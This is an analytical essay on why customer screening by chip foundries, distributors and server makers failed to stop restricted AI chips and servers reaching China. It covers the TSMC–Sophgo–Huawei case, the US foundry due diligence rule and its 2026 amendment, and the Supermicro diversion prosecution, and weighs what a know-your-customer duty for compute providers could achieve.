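# Why foundry and distributor customer screening failed, and what it means for know-your-customer rules on AI computing power

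## How chips and computing power are sold, and what a seller is meant to check

Customer screening is the checks a seller makes on a buyer before and after a sale. Banks screen customers to comply with money-laundering laws, and exporters do so because some goods cannot legally go to certain people. Since October 2022, anyone shipping the most powerful AI chips to China has needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. But factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, other companies build them into servers, and many shipments never pass through the United States. Enforcement therefore relies heavily on screening by the companies along the way, each of which has to know something about the next buyer.

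Restricted chips and computing power rented over the internet have nevertheless kept reaching customers who used someone else's name. One proposed remedy is a legal know-your-customer (KYC) duty for compute providers, the companies that rent out AI computing power from their data centres. They would have to identify customers and their owners, assess the risk and keep monitoring it. Whether this would have helped depends on which check failed in each case and who was in a position to make it.

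### From the designer to the tenant

NVIDIA, the American company that designs the best-known AI chips, owns no chip factory. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), its wafers come from foundries, which manufacture chips their customers have designed. The report names two foundries, TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) and Samsung. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble, test and package the products.

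A foundry's customer is the chip's designer, and the foundry knows far less about a small, new design firm than about NVIDIA. It has the design files and the order volume, but it does not see the product in which the chip will end up. TSMC told shareholders in its annual report for 2025 that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished goods, and that foundries may be unable to verify the chip features on which export controls depend. It therefore relies on a practice it calls "No ECCN, No Shipment". Customers must state the end use of their product and its export control classification number (ECCN), the code that helps determine whether it needs a licence. This check is weak because the information comes from the customer being checked.

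Still, a foundry can work some things out for itself. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's standing guidance on knowing one's customer, includes a method for estimating how many transistors a chip has. The foundry multiplies the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the area of the die, the single piece of silicon. For example, a process with 100 million transistors per square millimetre and a die of 400 square millimetres give 40 billion. An order for a Chinese company calls for further inquiry if the count is above 50 billion and the product will also contain high-bandwidth memory. The method tends to overestimate, so a foundry can rely on a result below that threshold, and it can check a close result by running its design tools on the layout file. The foundry has more difficulty knowing what happens afterwards, because a designer may join several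 dies in one package. It need not count the dies it did not make.

The packaging company (OSAT), which assembles and tests chips after the foundry has made them, is better placed than the foundry to see how many dies go into the package and whether memory sits beside them. This is one reason the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 involves both kinds of company. The rule presumes that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, foundries must look into both their design customers and their packaging partners.

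Finished chips go to server makers, distributors and large cloud companies. The *Segment Information* note in NVIDIA's accounts separates direct customers, who buy from NVIDIA, from indirect customers, who buy through direct ones. The note also suggests that NVIDIA has less information about buyers further down the chain. NVIDIA *estimates* that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. The company may well hold better records than it publishes, but an estimated share by region, though enough for investors, would not help anyone check a particular order.

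A seller may be unable to learn who will use the chips or servers it sells to a distributor for resale. Distributors depend on their customer lists and have an honest reason to keep them from a supplier who might sell to those customers directly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), a guide to filling in export declarations, covers the case of a foreign reseller that refuses to name its customers when asked. The seller has shown diligence by asking, and may declare the reseller as the recipient. The declaration is then truthful and complete even though it names no end user. BIS, which is also part of the Commerce Department, is stricter about AI chips. Its guidance says the seller must resolve uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user of advanced computing items before going ahead.

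The chain ends at a data centre, whose operator sees the machines arrive and knows who pays for space and electricity. If a compute provider owns the machines, it rents out their computing power, which lawyers call infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider sees each customer's account, payment method and pattern of use, but the customer may be renting on behalf of someone else or renting the capacity out again. Since no goods move, there is no shipping form to fill in. NVIDIA, several sales back, would ordinarily know nothing about the customer.

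### Which sales need a licence, and since when

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export. An exporter may need one because of the item, the destination or the people involved. The Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Country Group D:5 is the set of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

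American export rules can also apply to goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can fall under US control because the factory relied on American technology. When BIS put two groups of Chinese chip designers on the Entity List in October 2023, foundries anywhere needed a licence to send them such chips. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, from the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that this also covers "parties acting on their behalf". A foundry can therefore breach the rule by supplying a front company, even if no listed name appears on the invoice.

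Three changes to US export controls form the background to the cases. In 2020 the United States tightened its controls on Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs its own chips, and TSMC stopped shipping to it that September. The United States introduced the first general controls on AI chips in October 2022, having already restricted NVIDIA's A100 and H100 in a letter to the company that August. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to the A800 and H800, which NVIDIA had made for the Chinese market. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

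Under the 2023 amendment, a seller has also needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to supply these chips to any company that has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) does. This applies wherever the buyer itself is located. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing a broader 2025 rule, exporters asked whether this requirement still held, and the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Renting computing power to such companies from data centres abroad is covered separately, under BIS's remote access rule, and only since 19 November 2026.

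### Buyer, consignee, end user, owner

In this hypothetical example, a Taiwanese server maker receives an order in 2024 for a hundred servers, each with eight restricted AI chips.

| Role | In this order | What the server maker sees without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Quillon Supply, a distributor in Singapore | Name, address and bank details: Quillon signs and pays |
| Consignee | Batu Lima Hosting, a data-centre operator in Malaysia | The delivery address |
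| End user | Osier Labs, an AI start-up registered in Dublin, which will run the servers remotely | Nothing, unless Quillon names it |
| Beneficial owner | Ms Lin, who owns a Shenzhen company, which owns a Luxembourg holding company, which owns Osier | Nothing |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing rules define the first three roles, but they don't list the owner as a role. The purchaser is the person abroad who has entered into the transaction. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives the goods, and the end-user is the person who "receives and ultimately uses" them. A freight company that only carries the goods is an intermediate consignee and cannot be the ultimate consignee or the end-user. People mix up the roles because one company often fills several of them.

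This sale needs a licence because Osier's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. In 2024 a server maker did not need a licence just because these machines were going to Malaysia, and the links to Singapore and Ireland would not have concerned it. None of the three companies is on the Entity List. Ms Lin is the beneficial owner, the person who in fact owns or controls the business. The licence rule depends instead on where her company has its headquarters, but a seller has to follow the same chain of shareholdings to find the owner or the headquarters.

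If Osier rents half the servers to a laboratory in a third country, the laboratory uses the chips but never receives them, so it does not fit the official definition of an end user well. A broader definition is more useful for tracing where computing power goes. Under that definition, the end user is whoever finally uses the chips or the computing power, regardless of who is named on the order form.

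### The ordinary checks

The simplest check is to match names. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* reports that BIS encourages exporters to research unfamiliar customers thoroughly and to run every customer against the Consolidated Screening List, a merged set of government lists that includes the Entity List. Matching finds only parties that the government has already listed under the names they are using, so Quillon, Batu Lima and Osier all pass. Comparing addresses as well can catch a few more, since a new company sometimes shares premises with a listed one.

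The next check is the end-use statement, in which the customer declares who will use the goods, where and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the fullest account of what it should contain for AI chips. It recommends that suppliers ask for a signed statement giving the customer's line of business and role in the deal, the delivery and installation addresses, the name of the end user if it is someone else, and the headquarters or ultimate parent of both. None of this is a general legal requirement. eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* sets out a formal statement for certain licence applications for major defence equipment, but a seller who believes an order needs no licence files no application. For AI chips, the statement is therefore mostly company practice. It is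 useful because Quillon would have to name Osier, refuse to answer, or lie in writing.

The seller can check who owns Osier only once it has heard of the company. BIS advises looking at the date of incorporation, because a company founded after October 2022 may exist to get round the controls. It also advises looking at the ownership structure up to the ultimate parent. A hurried check would stop at a register extract showing the Luxembourg holding company. If the customer will not disclose where its parent is headquartered, the refusal is a red flag, meaning a fact that obliges a careful seller to ask more before going ahead with the deal.

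The official lists of red flags include orders that don't fit the buyer's business, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. For AI chips, they include a buyer with almost no online presence, a bulk order to a residential address, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that exporters have no general duty to "go behind" what a customer tells them, but they must inquire if there is a red flag. A seller who goes ahead without a satisfactory explanation risks being treated as having had "knowledge" of a violation, which export law defines broadly.

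Checks after delivery are the least extensive. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests that suppliers obtain a written attestation from the data centre that the end user may operate there, and calls site visits or independent auditors a best practice. It recommends additional scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, very roughly the scale of a thousand eight-chip servers. If the customer is a compute provider, suppliers should have it attest that it is not giving companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau access for training AI models. An inspector at Batu Lima would find a hundred servers running in their racks. That would be evidence that they had not been stolen or resold by that day, but it would not show who was using them remotely.

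Most of this is advice, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make it binding for a particular sale by writing it into a licence. BIS now does this for some chips bound for China. One of the conditions it set in January 2026 requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### What counts as a screening failure

Restricted chips in a Chinese machine room do not by themselves prove that a seller failed. *China acquired US-restricted Nvidia AI chips*, a 2024 Reuters story carried by the South China Morning Post, reported on Chinese tenders for servers containing such chips. NVIDIA replied that the tenders specified products "exported and widely available before the restrictions", and the server makers said that they had complied with the law or would investigate. Newer evidence is also inconclusive. C4ADS, an American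 non-profit that traces illicit trade, reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes bought, often within large mixed orders and from regional resellers with no established licence to sell NVIDIA products. Some may have been smuggled, but the contracts alone do not establish when the chips left their maker, and one contract was for four A100s, which anyone could lawfully ship to China until 2022.

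A screening failure, in the sense relevant to KYC duties, meets two conditions. First, chips or computing power went, without a licence, to someone for whom the law required one. Second, a seller in the chain could have discovered this through an ordinary check, using information it had or could have got by asking.

The first condition excludes sales that are legal but unpopular. In August 2025 the US government licensed NVIDIA to sell some of its H20 chips to certain Chinese customers, which brought in about $60 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists licensed chips and "third-party computing" among the parts of the supply chain still open to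 China. Objections to any of this are objections to the policy. The line between legal and illegal sales is less clear for rented computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals as "contestable".

The second condition leaves out crimes that no reasonable check would have caught. If Osier had been a real Irish business with Irish owners, passed every inspection for a year and then quietly resold the servers, the server maker would have had nothing to find at the time of sale. Daniel Gerkin, a lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, told Reuters that chips can be diverted without the manufacturer's knowledge because the manufacturer sees little of what happens downstream.

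In some cases a check would have worked, but nobody had to make it. These cases fall between those of the careless seller and the helpless one. If Quillon's order raises no red flag, the server maker may take Quillon at its word and never hear of Osier or Ms Lin. The chips then go to a company that needed a licence, even though the server maker has broken no duty to inquire. The rules are at fault in such cases, and a legal duty to ask could make the most difference there.

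## The customer and the designer: how TSMC came to make Huawei's chips

A foundry normally assumes that the company ordering a chip also designed it. TSMC's dealings with Sophgo, a Chinese chip design firm, are the main public case in which that assumption appears to have been wrong. TSMC made chips for Sophgo, and chips of the same kind were found in AI processors from Huawei, which TSMC had stopped supplying in September 2020. Sophgo denies any involvement. The case led the United States to write a rule requiring foundries to check the chip as well as the customer.

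### From Sophgo's orders to Huawei's processor

TSMC manufactured the Ascend 910, the first of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, before the 2020 cut-off. Huawei then had to turn to SMIC, China's leading foundry, whose manufacturing process is less mature than TSMC's.

Sophgo looked like a legitimate customer. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* describes it as a specialist in AI chips for particular tasks such as video analysis, with links to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines whose boss reportedly co-founded Sophgo. The article calls any involvement with Huawei surprising, because Bitmain depends on TSMC's factories and would hardly want to lose access to them. But in an August letter, the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China (2026) called Sophgo a front company. He wrote that TSMC had produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers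 for Sophgo, which ordered them as if they were for its own products, and dated the supply to 2023 and 2024.

TechInsights, a Canadian firm outside the supply chain that takes electronic products apart to examine them, opened an Ascend 910B in 2024 and found a chip made by TSMC. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) presented this as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough of its own advanced chips. The Japan Times (2024) reported that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and that TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. In a statement quoted by TechNode (2024), TSMC said it had contacted the department proactively and was "not aware of TSMC being the subject of any investigation at this time".

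Li, in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, gives a second account of what prompted TSMC to act. Citing Reuters and Bloomberg, Li reports that TSMC went to the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for something resembling the Ascend processor. TSMC reportedly refused this order, which was separate from the ones it had already filled. Both accounts could be true, but the sequence matters. If the order came first, TSMC's staff were able to recognise a Huawei design on their own. If TechInsights had already told them what to look for, the refusal is much weaker evidence of what they could have noticed in 2023.

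TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, Sophgo said that it complied with the law, had no direct business links with Huawei, and had sent TSMC an internal investigation report to show that it was not involved. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the United States changed its rules in 2020. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

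The best-supported part of this story is that TSMC made the dies, for which TechInsights has physical evidence. TechInsights found them again in 2025 in multiple samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Sophgo's role is an inference from TSMC's decision to cut it off and from what US officials and legislators have said since. The claim that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC, comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, as TechSpot reported in April 2025.

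TSMC also dropped other customers over similar concerns, according to the House committee's letter. One was PowerAIR, a company in Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported in January 2025 that TSMC had ended the relationship after a customer review raised concerns about US export controls and Huawei. The reported reason was a concern, not a finding that chips had been diverted. A customer like PowerAIR is harder to screen than Sophgo, which was openly Chinese, because a Singapore company can have a Chinese owner or client that doesn't appear in its order.

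### How many dies, and what TSMC may have to pay

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports CSIS's estimate of about two million dies, which CSIS attributed to government officials. Other analysts put the number at about 2.9 million. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* cites a similar estimate for the stockpile that Huawei built up through Sophgo.

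The $500 million in wafers, a figure the House committee took from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a rough check on both estimates of the number of dies. The Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips. About 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If TSMC charged around $10,000 a wafer, a common outside estimate for its 7-nanometre process, Sophgo's $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, with room for four million dies. Two million good dies would mean that half worked, and 2.9 million would mean that nearly three-quarters did. Neither share is implausible, so the spending figure doesn't show which estimate is closer.

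Each 910C uses two dies, so two million dies are enough for up to a million processors, before any losses in packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend processors of all kinds in 2025 and that much of its stockpile of foreign parts went into them. The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo may therefore have supplied a large part of a year's output at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

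The US investigation of TSMC has had no publicly known outcome. In April 2025 TechSpot, again citing Reuters, reported that TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. Twice the $500 million in orders is $1 billion, so the reported sum looks like the legal maximum and is little guide to what the Commerce Department will demand. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the department for holding TSMC accountable. But in August 2026, almost two years after the teardown, the committee's chairman still called the penalty "potential".

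### What TSMC could have seen

TSMC had two legal reasons not to ship these dies. The first was that Huawei was on the Entity List, but to act on that, TSMC would have had to discover that Sophgo was acting for Huawei. The second was that, from November 2023 at the latest, AI chips above a certain performance needed a licence for any customer in China, and TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. If TSMC had established how powerful the chip was, it could have stopped the later shipments without learning about Huawei.

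The US measure of that power is total processing performance (TPP). It can be calculated from a typical data sheet by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, which is the main threshold. A second threshold covers chips with a lower total but high performance for their size. TPP depends on a chip's architecture and clock speed as well as its transistors, so a foundry cannot determine it from a wafer. TSMC therefore relied on what its customers declared.

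But TSMC could see the size of the die. Epoch AI puts the practical maximum for a single die at about 850 square millimetres, so a die of 665 square millimetres is almost four-fifths of the maximum size. Large dies are expensive because each is more likely to contain a defect, and companies don't usually pay for them unless they need a lot of computing power on one chip. A firm known for video-analysis chips might have been planning a product that needed it, but it was reasonable to ask what that product was.

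The die's size also allows the usual estimate of its transistor count, which multiplies area by transistor density. TSMC reportedly made the dies on its 7-nanometre process, which outside estimates put at around 90 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a die of 665 square millimetres would hold about 60 billion. Since October 2023, a count above 50 billion had been a red flag for products with high-bandwidth memory (stacked chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data). The true count would have been lower than the estimate, and TSMC might not have known about the memory if another company did the packaging. Even so, the estimate was high enough to justify a closer look at the layout file.

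The quantity is harder to explain. Two or three million very large dies in about two years would have made Sophgo one of the world's biggest suppliers of AI processors by volume. Epoch AI counts 4.5 million AI chips sold by NVIDIA in 2025. Sophgo's link with Bitmain partly excuses the failure to question the order, because companies that make mining machines order chips in enormous numbers, though their chips are typically small. There was also an obvious market for a Chinese data-centre chip in 2023, since the United States had cut Chinese AI companies off from NVIDIA's best products. But a foundry that accepted this explanation would have been agreeing to supply the buyers that the export controls were meant to exclude.

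Finally, TSMC might have noticed that the design resembled the Ascend 910 it had once made for Huawei, but this is the weakest of the clues. A successor need not share its predecessor's layout, and foundries keep each customer's designs secret. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which contains the foundry due diligence rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that contracts may prohibit a foundry from analysing a design file and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

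TSMC needed no such analysis to know the die size and order volume, which were in its own production records. Together they were reason enough to ask Sophgo who would buy the finished product. It is not publicly known whether TSMC asked or what Sophgo replied, so it is hard to say how careless TSMC was and how well it was deceived.

### How the foundry due diligence rule works

BIS published the rule in January 2025 and required compliance from the end of that month. It judged that the older guidance left foundries too dependent on what customers told them. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits, either alone or once a packaging company had built them into something more powerful, and the red flag did not cover those chips. BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that the manufacturers can verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and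 it can work out the transistor count with the packaging company.

The rule requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain logic chips are restricted AI chips designed for data centres. The presumption covers any logic chip made on a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. This includes many phone and computer processors. Unless the company can overcome the presumption, it must follow the licence rules for AI chips, and a customer's word is not enough to overcome it. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so a distributor selling the finished chip does not have to make it.

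The rule provides three ways out. In the first, the designer vouches for the chip, but only certain designers may do so. BIS named 33 approved designers at the start, including NVIDIA, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek. Others can apply to a committee of US government agencies, which looks at their compliance history, relationships with other companies and ability to prevent diversion. A company cannot join the list if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

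A designer can also hold temporary status as an authorised designer. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that mostly belong to international export control arrangements, and it must have no parent in a D:5 country or Macau. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes on to BIS. Until 13 April 2026 these conditions were enough. Since then a designer must also have applied for approved status, and its authorisation ends 180 days after it applies. If an approved or authorised designer supplies a data sheet showing that the chip is below the performance limits, the foundry may rely on it.

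The second way out is for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry must count the transistors in all the advanced logic dies in the package, which prevents a customer from avoiding the limit by ordering several dies that each fall below it and joining them later. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit is 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 onwards. The text provides no higher limit for 2028, probably by oversight.

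The third way uses the same limits, but an approved packaging company makes the attestation. BIS approved 24 such companies at first, including Amkor, ASE and Samsung. A foundry that sends its dies to a packaging company not on this list can't use that company's count, even if it is accurate.

Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on the restricted or presumed-restricted chips they sell to authorised designers, with product names and quantities. Each report includes a know-your-customer form of 21 yes-or-no questions. The foundry has to find out, for example, whether any company in the designer's ownership structure is headquartered in a D:5 country, whether the designer shares technical leaders with a listed organisation, and whether the quantity ordered fits the designer's size. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag.

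This form applies only to authorised designers. Under the original rule, a designer from elsewhere could rely on the transistor count, and the foundry did not have to fill in the form. The foundry still had its ordinary duties to screen names and follow up red flags, but the additional protection on this route came almost entirely from checking the product.

### A chip like Huawei's under the rule

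Suppose Sophgo had placed its order in February 2025, still unsuspected and not on the Entity List. It would have asked TSMC for a 665-square-millimetre die on a 7-nanometre process and said that the chip was for video analysis and below the performance limits.

The process is newer than 16 nanometres, so TSMC must presume that the die is a restricted AI chip. Sophgo's statement cannot overcome that presumption, because a designer headquartered in China can be neither approved nor authorised. TSMC can therefore overcome it only with the transistor count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's corrected text, issued in February 2025, keeps the older guidance's quick estimate of that count, with design tools for close cases. The table assumes 90 million transistors per square millimetre and adds a smaller die for comparison.

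| Finished package | Estimated transistors | Result under the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| One die of 665 mm² | 60 billion | Over 30 billion: licence needed for China |
| Two dies of 665 mm², as in the 910C | 120 billion | Over 30 billion: licence needed for China |
| One die of 250 mm² | 22.5 billion | Presumption overcome if TSMC or an approved packaging company does the packaging |
| Two dies of 250 mm² | 45 billion | Over 30 billion on the quick estimate: licence needed for China unless the design tools give a lower count |

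The large die would clearly exceed the limit of 30 billion transistors. To stay below it, the die would have to hold fewer than about 45 million transistors per square millimetre, half of what the process allows. TSMC would therefore have had to apply for a licence or turn the order down, without needing to know anything about Huawei. If Sophgo had wanted to collect the bare dies and arrange the packaging itself in China, neither counting route would have been available.

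The main advantage of screening the product is that a front company can invent a business and hire respectable directors, but it can't shrink a large die. However, the method depends on someone trustworthy seeing the finished package, and it works less well the closer a chip is to the limit. The 250-square-millimetre die could go into a harmless product or a weaker AI chip, so the customer's identity still matters for orders of that kind.

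### A rule of uncertain force, and its 2026 amendment

Four months after the rule appeared, it became unclear whether it still had any effect. The presumption requires a foundry to treat a chip as restricted, but a different regulation determines where restricted chips need a licence. The worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls published the same week. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

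Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a July letter that this had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement that made it work. Foundries might again be able to make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries such as Singapore or Malaysia. As evidence that officials knew of the problem, she noted that BIS had first uploaded a guidance document under a file name containing "fdd", the abbreviation for the foundry rule, and later renamed it. The file name is weak evidence of what officials thought, but her legal argument was stronger, and the Republican chairman of the House committee made much the same one three weeks later. He added that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule, so the loophole may have had little practical effect. He urged the Commerce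 Department to enforce the measure, Alper reported.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that deals mostly with overseas data centres, formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and reduced the ways of overcoming the foundry presumption. The South Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer is located, or has its ultimate parent, in a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such designers have only the first route left, which requires approved or authorised status.

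Previously, TSMC could have made and packaged the 250-square-millimetre die from the table for a Singapore design firm, counted its transistors and shipped it. Now the firm must first get onto the US government's approved list, because Singapore is not among the places whose designers can be authorised. A Chinese designer can't be approved or authorised under the 2025 eligibility conditions, so any chip it orders on a process of 16 nanometres or below would be presumed restricted, even a small one for a phone.

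BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that want to use advanced chip factories elsewhere. The Korean report describes the scheme the change is meant to prevent, in which Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, keep each chip below the transistor limit and order AI chips from factories in Korea or Taiwan. It is unclear whether anyone had done this on a significant scale. The House chairman had asked BIS in August whether it had found any diversion resulting from foundries failing to observe the rule. But the rule did leave a gap, because the counting routes placed so little weight on who the designer was. The amendment reintroduces the customer check for designers in the countries that BIS considers most risky, while designers elsewhere can still use the transistor count.

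### Industry's objections

Chip companies had asked for clearer instructions, and BIS presented the rule as a response. It still met with reservations. *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, contains comments and questions on individual provisions. Other difficulties have emerged since.

The most obvious difficulty is that the presumption covers every advanced logic chip, so it catches far more ordinary products than AI processors. BIS conceded that its scope might include a "substantial number of low-risk transactions" and relied on the three exits to release them. It argued that most of advanced foundries' business comes from designers in places whose companies could qualify as authorised, and it expected only 375 additional licence applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions related to the rule,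 taking 385 hours in all. That is less than 14 minutes each, which seems optimistic if many of them include a form with 21 questions about a company's owners, managers and addresses.

TSMC is largely right that it can't see who ends up using its chips, but the rule doesn't require it to. A foundry has to know its process, the area of the die and, with help from the packaging company, what else is in the package.

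The complaint from smaller companies is more persuasive. According to 이, the counting routes were used mainly by small and medium-sized designers without approved status, and the 2026 amendment affects those in countries it restricts. Six of the 24 packaging companies on the original list are Korean, and they may lose work because their attestations no longer help such customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the restrictions depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, so an honest Malaysian start-up faces the same obstacle as a front company. The government answers that the start-up can apply for approval, but it has to wait while several agencies examine its ownership and record, and a new firm has little record to show.

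Transistor counts are also an imperfect measure of performance. A large networking chip may contain more than 30 billion transistors without being much use for AI. BIS accepts that the limit will catch some chips like this because missing an advanced AI chip would be more dangerous. It considers a chip below the limit "very unlikely" to be one. BIS plans to raise the limit in 2027 and 2029 because it expects ordinary chips to keep gaining transistors. The higher limits will apply only to packages without high-bandwidth memory, since nearly all leading AI processors use this memory and most phones and laptops do not.

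## The named end user and the real one: servers sent on to China

A server maker can tell that a machine with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips is restricted, whoever orders it, without counting transistors. Whether the sale is legal depends mostly on who will get the machine. In a series of prosecutions since 2025, US authorities have alleged that companies named on the paperwork passed such hardware on to buyers in China. The largest case concerns about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer. Prosecutors accuse one of its founders of taking part.

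### Receiving a server and using it

BIS defines the end user as someone abroad who both receives and uses the goods. A company that signs the contract, pays and takes delivery, but then sends the goods elsewhere, is an intermediary, even if it held them for a month.

Receiving AI servers leaves different evidence from using them. Delivery produces a signature and, for a while, servers in a building. To use a large number of them, a company needs a data centre with enough power and cooling, and computing work for them to do. Evidence of delivery is much easier for sellers to collect than evidence of use, and a middleman can honestly supply it.

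Under the definition, the end user must also be abroad. When one American company sells servers to another, nothing has been exported yet and there may be no foreign end user to name. A seller who knows the buyer means to ship them to China can still be guilty of a crime, but one who doesn't know has much less reason to ask.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in the company's Taiwan office. Prosecutors say he was a general manager, while the company told Fox News he was a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty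 in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the indictment lists NVIDIA's B200, H100 and H200 chips, and servers containing them, as restricted goods.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. According to the charges, they told executives at a Southeast Asian company, referred to as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the machines in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China without a licence.

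Company-1's orders needed Supermicro's internal approval. According to prosecutors, the defendants and Company-1's executives obtained it with false records showing Company-1 as the end user.

The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a figure for what reached China only from late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege at least $510 million worth of servers went there, about a fifth of the two-year total. If an eight-chip server cost roughly $300,000 to $500,000, Company-1 bought about 5,000 to 8,000 of them. Running them all would take 50 to 80 megawatts, at about 10 megawatts per thousand servers. An end user on that scale should be able to show its supplier a very large data centre, or at least a contract for space in one.

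Before Supermicro audited warehouses in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled them with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the ones Company-1 was supposed to be storing there. Prosecutors say that Sun and a broker later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The department's announcement does not make clear whether the dummies fooled anyone.

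#### Help from inside the seller

Customer screening assumes that the seller's own people want to know the truth. If the charges are right, two of Supermicro's people were working against its compliance team. An outsider trying to deceive a manufacturer has to guess which documents will satisfy it, but a senior vice president can find out, and can also learn which customers it has turned down.

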